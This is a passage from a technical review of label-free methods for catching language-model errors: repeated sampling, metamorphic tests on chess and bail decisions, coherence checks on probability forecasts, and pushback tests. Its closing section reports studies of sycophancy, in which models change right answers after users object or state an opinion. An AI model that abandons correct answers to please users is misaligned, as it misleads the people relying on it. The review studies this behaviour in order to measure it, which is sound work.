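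The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, which makes a model give its most probable answer more often than it would at 1. If a model chooses between two one-token answers and picks the wrong one 95% of the time at temperature 1, it will pick it 99.7% of the time at 0.5. All 15 samples will then agree 96% of the time, compared with 46% at temperature 1. Some of the errors in the study might have shown up as disagreement at a higher temperature.

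Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of model from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The check therefore misses a growing share of the errors. Even so, a unanimous answer from a larger model can be more reliable, as these invented figures for 1,000 questions show:

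| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, all samples agree | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, samples vary | 300 | 100 |
| Right, all samples agree | 400 | 750 |
| Right, samples vary | 250 | 100 |
| Share of errors that the check misses | 14% | 33% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 11% | 6% |

Repeated errors are a particular problem where many people believe something false, since models learn from what people write. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model hardly varied its answers in either case.

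 The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model hardly varied its answers in either case.

Rewording the question is a stronger test than repeating it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, including SelfCheckGPT, on two small open models. They sorted the models' wrong answers by whether any rewording, change of instructions or change of sampling settings produced the right answer. For 36% of the errors, none of these changes did, and the model never expressed doubt. They call these persistent errors confabulations, almost the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. Even when an error persists, the model may give a different wrong answer each time. This may be why seven detectors based on uncertainty did no worse on persistent errors than on those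 that rewording could fix, missing about a third of each.

When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that let the model say "I don't know", the share of errors that were persistent and never accompanied by doubt fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed half of the remaining errors, though results varied widely between methods. Letting the model admit doubt is therefore an easy way to expose many persistent errors, but those that remain are harder to detect.

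### How often agreement is wrong

Ding's audit shows how unreliable high agreement can be on hard questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants sampled 50 answers per question, 265,000 in total, from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and its smaller versions, mini and nano, at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

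For each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding calculated the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was right. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA and had the lowest correlation. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases and 52% of all cases, so high agreement barely reduced the risk of error. These figures imply that flagging every case with less than 80% agreement would have flagged about 29% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.56. GPT-4.1 mini did better when prompted to reason step by step. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% for all its answers.

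Guessing explains some of the weakness on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out the effect for a model that knows the answer to a share K of questions and guesses the rest. If a guess is right with probability c, the model's accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so even the best signal can only rank known answers above wrong ones, and its AUROC is at most

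K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

If a model answers 39% of four-option questions correctly, K is 18%, more than half of its right answers are lucky guesses, and the limit is about 0.73. At GPT-4.1's 48% accuracy, the limit would be about 0.82, so guessing alone can't explain the poor result.

Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, shuffled the options in two ways, and sampled 50 answers for each order. A model that chooses by content should pick the same option wherever it appears. GPT-4.1's majority choice stayed the same in all the orders for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for 35%. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though estimates from 48 questions are rough. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. Fifty samples with the options in one order can't reveal such a bias, because it affects every sample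 in the same way, but shuffling the options reveals it by making the answers disagree.

Ding's data have several weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded exactly which version of each model they used. Some GPQA answer keys may be ambiguous or wrong. Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini without being more accurate. The difference in correlation was too small to distinguish from chance.

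Agreement was more useful for deciding how many samples to take. Stopping as soon as a consensus emerged would have cut the number of samples by 60% without making the majority answers less accurate. Agreement worked less well for choosing between models. A system that started with a cheap model and passed low-agreement questions to more expensive ones reached at most 36% accuracy, while using mini for every question reached 40%.

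### Models that reason before answering

The models in Ding's main study had no special training in reasoning, but many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. Althoubi isolated the effect of this reasoning by testing two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off. Each version answered questions from five benchmarks, eight times each.

Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this probability is

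Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If a model gives six wrong answers, four of one kind and two of another, the chance that two picked at random match is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised the average chance of a match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase also appeared when Althoubi looked only at problems the model got wrong in both modes, so it wasn't simply because reasoning left a harder set of errors.

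More concentrated errors should make agreement a worse signal, and its AUROC did fall slightly. For the smaller model, turning reasoning on lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92 on those maths problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks combined. The larger model's AUROC fell similarly. The effect is uncertain, however, because turning reasoning on made agreement a worse signal on only three of the five individual benchmarks.

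The strongest evidence for agreement as a sign of correctness comes from *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026), which tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and trivia. With 100 samples per question, self-consistency had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities. Self-consistency scores differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 4 percentage points on maths and 14 on the other questions. These results may differ from Ding's because of the models, the questions or both, since school maths and trivia are very different from GPQA.

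Zollo and colleagues also found a way to avoid taking 100 samples. They trained a predictor to estimate an answer's self-consistency, which is the probability that a second answer would match it. For training, they needed only two answers to each of many questions and a record of whether the two answers matched. The trained predictor needs only one answer to a new question. They prove that, with enough data, its predictions match self-consistency on average. They can't prove the same for accuracy, because the remaining gap depends on how far self-consistency differs from correctness, which can't be measured without labels. The predictor was also worse than full sampling at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

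Evidence on leading commercial models is thinner. Ding put 48 GPQA questions to three versions of Anthropic's Claude, which reason internally, and sampled ten answers per question from each version. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% were wrong. Ding couldn't control the temperature or confirm that the samples were independent. The results may also understate Opus's accuracy. Its majority answers were right on only 58% of the questions, while in Althoubi's tests the smaller Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, got at least half its samples right on about two-thirds of the GPQA questions.

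### Right once and right every time

Leading models still make errors that vary from one attempt to the next, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

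A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. A user who tries a question once and gets a good answer may therefore overestimate how reliable the model is.

Unlike self-consistency, this kind of consistency counts only right answers, so measuring it requires an answer key. But the results suggest that repetition could expose many of these failures. Given four attempts, the five best models succeeded on every group of prompts, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. If a model misreads a picture the same way every time, asking again would not expose the error.

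Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's starting questions for difficulty, keeping a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models probably make mistakes less often on the simple questions people ask them every day.

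## Logical tests where the right answer is unknown

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again will not expose the error. Asking a different question might, if the two right answers must be related in a known way. Software engineers used this idea long before large language models existed, to test programs when nobody had the correct output to compare against. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If every road runs both ways, the two distances must match, so a difference means the program has a bug.

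This test catches a bug only if the bug affects the two runs differently, so it would miss a program that doubled every distance. Chen and colleagues expected that bugs would usually affect the runs differently, because a program that handles partial routes badly will probably make a different mistake when it starts from the other end. The rule must also hold for the case being tested. On a map with one-way streets, a correct program can give different distances in the two directions, and the tester would report a bug that doesn't exist.

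### Chess positions that must be worth the same

Fluri and colleagues used rules of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess at a superhuman level. The program searches through possible continuations and rates a position from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). They tested four rules:

- **Mirroring.** If White and Black swap positions, their prospects swap too.
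- **Rotation and reflection.** Only pawns and castling depend on which way the board faces. Without them, turning or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the move that the program rates best should leave its evaluation about the same.

The table shows how often two evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount.

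| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 19.1% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In one position, rotating the board changed White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. Since the true chance is the same in both orientations, at least one estimate must be off by 35 percentage points or more. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move let White checkmate, and after it the program's estimate for Black fell to 0%.

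The failure rates for different rules are not directly comparable. The rotation test used randomly generated positions with four pieces a side and recorded the largest difference over several rotations and reflections, which will find more failures than a single comparison. An evaluation that is wrong in the same way for both colours always passes the mirroring test, so the low failure rate for mirroring does not mean that the evaluations are accurate.

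The program was more consistent when it examined more positions. Under the recommended-move rule, 4.5% of evaluations changed by more than 0.25 when the program examined a single position, 0.1% when it examined 400, and 0.05% when it examined 1,600.

Testing random positions is an inefficient way to find the worst errors, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them deliberately. Their algorithm started with 1,000 random boards and favoured those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. It swapped pieces between these boards, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With the program at its strongest setting, rotation changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 for 0.4% of the boards the algorithm examined, compared with 0.01% of random boards. A tester who had tried only random boards would have greatly underestimated how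 easily an opponent could find a position that the program misjudges. Because the algorithm favoured boards with inconsistent evaluations, the 0.4% is not an estimate of how often the program errs in ordinary games.

The same approach works for decisions with no agreed answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from a real dataset. They then changed each suspect's criminal record for better or worse and asked again. Whatever the right decision was, a worse record should not make bail more likely. For 78 suspects (5%), the decision moved in the wrong direction. Most of these changes were to or from "undecided", and only 10 were between yes and no. The researchers think violations were rare because each case contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to follow a simple rule. That rule may still be a bad one, since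 a model that refused bail to everyone would never violate the test.

### Putting a price on inconsistent forecasts

Forecasts are easier to test than bail decisions because probability theory supplies many rules to check them against. Paleka and colleagues used ten of these rules. They had GPT-4o turn each forecasting question into a set of related ones, then asked the forecaster every question separately.

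A model's forecasts vary a little even when the question stays the same, and an election forecast that changes from 48% to 50% between runs is no great concern. A consistency check therefore needs to measure the size of a violation. The arbitrage metric does this by treating the forecasts as opening prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns ln q − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. When the prices contradict each other, the trader can move them to make a profit whatever happens. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

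For an event with a stated probability of a, whose opposite has a stated probability of b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The square roots are √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.447 and √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The trader earns this by moving the probability of the event to about 45% and that of its opposite to about 55%. Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. If the forecaster had said 50% and 51%, V would be only about 0.0001.

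The metric gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite also add up to ten points less than 100%, but their V is 0.057, more than five times as high. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is eleven times the 1% given by the second.

### Which rules track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes to test whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They took 242 from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used another 1,000 that language models had generated from news articles or by varying such questions. All of them resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended.

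They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

In the table, F(A) is the forecast for event A. The middle column shows whether a forecaster that always forecasts 50% would pass. The last two columns show how forecasters' average violation of each rule correlates with their Brier score. A positive number means forecasters who broke the rule less tended to be more accurate.

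| Rule | What must hold | Always 50% passes? | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A reworded) | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
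| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most their sum | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(A) is the average of F(A given B) and F(A given not B), weighted by F(B) and 1 − F(B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

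How consistently forecasters followed the conditional rule predicted their accuracy well on both sets of questions. Consistency with the negation rule predicted accuracy fairly well on the market questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that followed it best tended to be slightly less accurate.

A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten rules. The three it breaks have the highest correlations on the news questions. A possible explanation is that a forecaster can satisfy rules like negation by staying close to 50%, while the conditional rules require different probabilities that are consistent with each other. If "A", "B given A" and "A and B" all get 50%, the forecasts are inconsistent because the first two imply 25% for the third. The arbitrage metric is then about 0.07, seven times the threshold. The pattern is not perfect, though, because the "but" rule had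 a correlation of only 0.20 on the market questions.

The negation test may also measure how well a model reads. When Fluri and colleagues ran an earlier version of it on GPT-3.5-turbo, many of the largest violations occurred because the model overlooked the word "not" or gave the probability of the wrong event. GPT-4 didn't have this problem. The share of negation pairs off by more than 20 percentage points fell from 53% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 11% for GPT-4, while the share of strong violations on a more complicated test based on Bayes' rule fell only from 69% to 59%. Simple tests may therefore stop being useful sooner than complicated ones as models improve.

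These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, several of which used the same model with different prompts, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Paleka and colleagues also accept that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But general ability doesn't seem to fully explain the correlations, since the models' error rates on a college-level knowledge exam had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions.

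### More consistent but not more accurate

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, writes a related one and prompts a base model to forecast both. It then calculates the consistent prices the trader would choose and returns the one for the original question.

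One round doesn't guarantee consistency, because the system pairs each question with a different partner. Suppose the base model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it and 70% to a rewording of that. The system moves the first forecast to about 55% and the second to about 65%, so they still disagree. Repeating the process brings them closer together but is expensive. With all ten rules, one round takes 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would cost roughly $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

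The researchers therefore tested only a few rules, using GPT-4o-mini as the base model. Four rounds with the negation rule cut the share of news question pairs that failed the negation test from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and the average violation of the conditional rule doubled. The Brier score improved to 0.175 after four rounds with paraphrases and to 0.173 after four with the expected-evidence rule. Combining negation and paraphrases worsened it to 0.202.

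The adjustment can make forecasts worse because it moves the better forecast as well as the worse one. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event and 60% to its opposite, which implies 40% for the event. ArbitrageForecaster would adjust the event's probability to 62%. Compared with the original 80% forecast, this raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.14 if the event happens and lowers it if it doesn't.

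*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set improves their total Brier score, whatever happens. This seems to conflict with the result above, but the theorem applies to the set as a whole, and an individual forecast can still get worse. If a model gives an event an 80% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the nearest consistent pair is 60% and 40%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.32, although the error for the first forecast rises from 0.04 to 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the total falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

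ArbitrageForecaster adjusts forecasts slightly differently but has the same limitation, and its Brier score covers only the original questions. If GPT-4o-mini was worse at forecasting the negated questions, combining the two forecasts would have improved its answers to those questions and worsened its answers to the originals. This could explain the worse score, although Paleka and colleagues don't establish the cause.

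### Dutch books and stock returns

Forecasts can pass every rule that a tester tries and still conflict when taken together. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti covers the whole set at once. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that makes a profit whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all.

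In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed using the theorem to evaluate language models without labels. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did so with stock returns in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Excluding the impossible and certain events, these ranges can form 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "in either of the middle two". They asked each question in a separate session, so the models couldn't see their other answers.

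To find the best Dutch book, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys, or sells if it is negative. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner minimum is the bettor's worst-case profit. The limit on the total number of tickets stops the bettor from making unlimited profits by betting more. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

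In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 together, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor receives a third from one narrow ticket and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.0111 in every case.

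This profit also measures how far the forecasts are from coherent. Andrews and Sarkar show that the probabilities can be made coherent by changing each one by at most this much, and that no smaller limit would work. In the example, at least one of the 14 probabilities has to change by 0.0111 or more.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of its 100 cases, far more than rounding could explain. Repeating the questions would not have revealed this incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

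The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, about 100 times as high. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The difference in coherence was larger than chance could easily explain for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with only 32 pairs for the difference in accuracy.

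A tester could therefore have ranked these models by accuracy fairly well from their coherence scores alone. But the test covered only one kind of forecast, and some models had training data that ran past the forecast dates, which might have improved their accuracy. The method also works before anyone can know the outcome. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day's return.

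### How the wording changes the score

Coherence also depends on what else is in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes that should not have affected the forecasts, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The most harmful were statements that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70% and that the user felt optimistic. The effect could be as large as a factor of ten.

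The test checks whether a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It can detect a pull towards 70% on every question, because this pushes the total above 100%. But if an optimistic note made the model raise the chance of a gain and lower the chance of a loss by the same amount, the total would not change and the test would miss the effect.

Adding relevant information to the prompt, either the company's name or a news headline, also made the forecasts less coherent. Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions reduced coherence too, although supplying the counts directly helped. A coherence score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that their 15 models would rank in the same order with different prompts.

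Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit almost to zero. When the model has all the questions at once, it can make its forecasts consistent with each other even if they are inaccurate. A tester who wants to find errors should therefore ask the questions separately.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

A larger set of questions makes it harder to pass a consistency check by hedging. On the 14 stock questions, a forecaster that always says 50% does worse than any of the 15 models. This forecaster gives 50% to each of the four separate ranges, for a total of 200%. A bettor who sells it a quarter of a ticket on each range receives 0.50 and pays out 0.25, for a guaranteed profit of 0.25.

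However, some bad forecasters would pass every consistency check, no matter how many questions they were asked. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster gives every event a probability of 1 if it includes that outcome and 0 if it doesn't, so the probabilities are perfectly coherent.

Dragonevskiy found that a model with 7 billion parameters had almost no measurable incoherence but was also close to fully confident on most items. Such a model may pass a consistency test because it expresses little doubt. A tester can check for this by measuring how often the stated probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, although very confident forecasts are sometimes justified.

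Incoherent forecasts can still be calibrated, meaning that events given a certain probability happen that often. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, considers a model that always correctly answers 0% or 100% when asked whether an event will happen, but always answers 50% when asked about the opposite event. The two answers contradict each other every time. Yet if the event happens half the time, both sets of answers are calibrated, even though the 50% answers are useless for predicting any particular case.

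A contradiction doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. Kato works out how much miscalibration a tester can prove from incoherent answers alone. In one example, the answers are 3/16 away from coherence on average, but the tester can prove only 1/16 of miscalibration in the individual answers. Reporting 3/16 as the model's calibration error would claim three times as much as the evidence supports.

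Kato then applied the method to four systems that return probabilities, including a commercial one, on two text-classification datasets. In the seven combinations of system and dataset that went through to the main test, the lower bound on the average calibration error ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. A lower bound of zero would have meant only that the method couldn't prove any miscalibration.

### Ranking models and flagging forecasts

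The correlations with accuracy in both forecasting studies compare whole models. They don't show that an inconsistent forecast is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one from the same model. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that break a rule | 100 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Wrong answers among those | 20 (20%) | 120 (30%) |
| Wrong answers among the rest | 180 (20%) | 180 (30%) |

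Comparing the models' consistency correctly identifies A as the better one. But each model's rule-breaking answers are wrong exactly as often as its other answers, so flagging them would be no better at catching errors than flagging answers at random.

Real models may not behave like this, since every contradiction involves at least one wrong answer. But the tester still has to work out which answer is wrong, and Kato proves that calibration raises a similar problem. A tester who has shown that a set of answers is miscalibrated can't tell which question is at fault without making assumptions about the others. In the stock example, the model may have given too little probability to one of the narrow ranges or too much to the wide one.

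Paleka and colleagues describe how to build a consistency score for a single question by generating several related questions. Comparing these scores with each question's Brier score would show whether they can flag bad forecasts, but Paleka and colleagues present the method only as preliminary work and don't report that comparison. Andrews and Sarkar compare only average profits with average Brier scores, so neither study shows how well logical tests find individual bad forecasts.

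### Faulty questions and false alarms

Badly made questions, like the pair about Paris, can also cause false alarms in tests of forecasts. The rules of chess determine whether rotating a board matters, but ordinary language is less precise. For example, Fluri and colleagues treat four questions about armed conflict between the United States and China as paraphrases that should get the same forecast. One is about at least 100 deaths and another is about at least 100 casualties. Since "casualties" often includes the wounded, a careful forecaster could reasonably give the second a higher probability. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand but accept they may have missed some faulty ones.

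Paleka and colleagues needed far more questions, so they used a language model to reject sets that didn't fit the intended rule. Their instructions to the model include an inference that is easy to get wrong. If at least half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, Asia won't necessarily have at least 3 billion people, because the question doesn't say that the world will have at least 6 billion people by then. Similarly, two questions that look like opposites could both have the answer yes, or both no, if their detailed conditions define the event differently.

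Errors in the questions matter more as models become more consistent, because they cause a larger share of the alarms. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 question pairs are faulty, and a model fails all 20 without making a mistake. If it also breaks the rule on 500 sound pairs, fewer than 4% of the alarms are false. Failure rates this high occurred in 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation test on more than half of the pairs. If a more consistent model breaks the rule on only 10 sound pairs, two-thirds of the alarms are false.

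Testers can reduce false alarms by using a weaker rule when they are unsure exactly how two questions are related. Kato points out that a wrong rule can make a statistically sound test refute the wrong thing, while weakening a rule can only make the test find fewer errors. For example, 100 deaths are also 100 casualties under any meaning of "casualties", so a tester can require only that the forecast for deaths be no higher than the forecast for casualties, rather than that the two be equal. This weaker rule would miss a forecaster who wrongly gave casualties a much higher probability, but it would not flag one whose higher forecast came from reading the question carefully.

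## Pushing back on an answer to expose sycophancy

In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, mentioning the user's gut feeling made a model's forecasts less coherent. Researchers have two more direct ways to measure this kind of influence.

In a cross-turn test, the model answers a question, the user objects in the next message, and the model answers again. In a paired-prompt test, the tester asks the question in two separate conversations and states the user's opinion in only one of them. Only the cross-turn test requires the model to keep or change an earlier answer.

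Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study challenged five models with one wording of the objection. Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment, published the same year, challenged ten models in five different ways. Both studies checked the answers against a key, and FlipFlop found that challenging the models made them less accurate. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies kept the basic measure, the flip rate, or the share of answers that change after an objection.

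### Flip rates in current models

A plain flip rate can overstate the user's influence, because a model may change its answer just because it has to answer twice. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore ran each test with and without the user's objection and subtracted the flip rate without the objection from the rate with it. The correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on some long arithmetic problems without any objection.

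The study tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral scenarios, asking whether the narrator had acted wrongly. In one condition, the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. In another, the user hesitantly disputed the model's answer without giving an opinion. The table shows how many percentage points each condition added to the flip rate of four models.

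| Model | Opposite opinion | Hesitant dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Neither stated opinions nor disputes noticeably changed Claude Opus 5's answers. Across models, sensitivity to opinions was almost uncorrelated with sensitivity to disputes, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. The models ranked similarly across different wordings of the same kind of pressure, with average correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for disputes. A tester who uses only "Are you sure?" could therefore give a good score to a model that readily adopts whatever opinion a user states.

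The two rankings became more alike when the models had to answer yes or no, partly because pressure made the models say "no" more often. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?". Under pressure, many models shifted towards "no" on both, so if a test uses only one of these questions, a preference for the word "no" can look like a change of judgement.

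Huang and Zhang also sampled 21 answers to each scenario before applying any pressure. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on scenarios where at least 4 of the 21 answers differed from the majority than on those where all 21 agreed. Pushback and repeated sampling therefore partly identify the same uncertain answers. But pushback can also expose instability that repeated sampling misses. Even on scenarios where all 21 of Claude Sonnet 5's answers agreed, an opposing opinion raised its flip rate by 17.5 points.

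### Which answer a flip counts against

When a model changes its answer after pushback, the change, like any other contradiction, does not show which answer is wrong. It is evidence against the first answer only if the model is more likely to change wrong answers than right ones.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) measured this with paired prompts on nine mostly older models. Each question had two options, and text added to the prompt claimed that experts or most people preferred one of them. On factual questions, the models changed 40% of their wrong answers when the added text favoured the right option, and 32% of their right answers when it favoured the wrong one. A tester without labels can create the same conditions by always arguing against the model's first answer. Treating every changed answer as a sign of error would give an AUROC of only about 0.54.

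GPT-4o was more selective. It answered 84.7% of the factual questions correctly, and it gave up 20.9% of its wrong answers but only 6.4% of its right ones. For 1,000 questions, these rates imply:

| | Answer changes | Answer stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 54 | 793 | 847 |
| First answer wrong | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| Total | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

When a model changes its answer after a challenge, the chance that its first answer was wrong rises from 15% to 37%. That is a good reason to check the question again, but not to accept the second answer, which is wrong in the other 63% of cases. An answer that stays the same is only slightly more likely to be right, since 13% of unchanged answers are wrong, compared with 15% of all answers.

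Two Qwen3 models gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so a flip was slight evidence that the first answer had been correct. On moral questions, the nine models followed helpful and misleading prompts equally often, at 37% each. But their initial answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the equal rates may reflect an inability to predict the labels rather than a failure to use relevant knowledge.

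Larger models seem to handle pushback better than very small ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, repeated the comparison on eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 568 trivia questions and four kinds of objection: simple doubt and appeals to authority, emotion and other people's opinions. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, right answers turned wrong at 5.0 times the rate that wrong answers turned right. The ratio was 0.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.7 for the largest.

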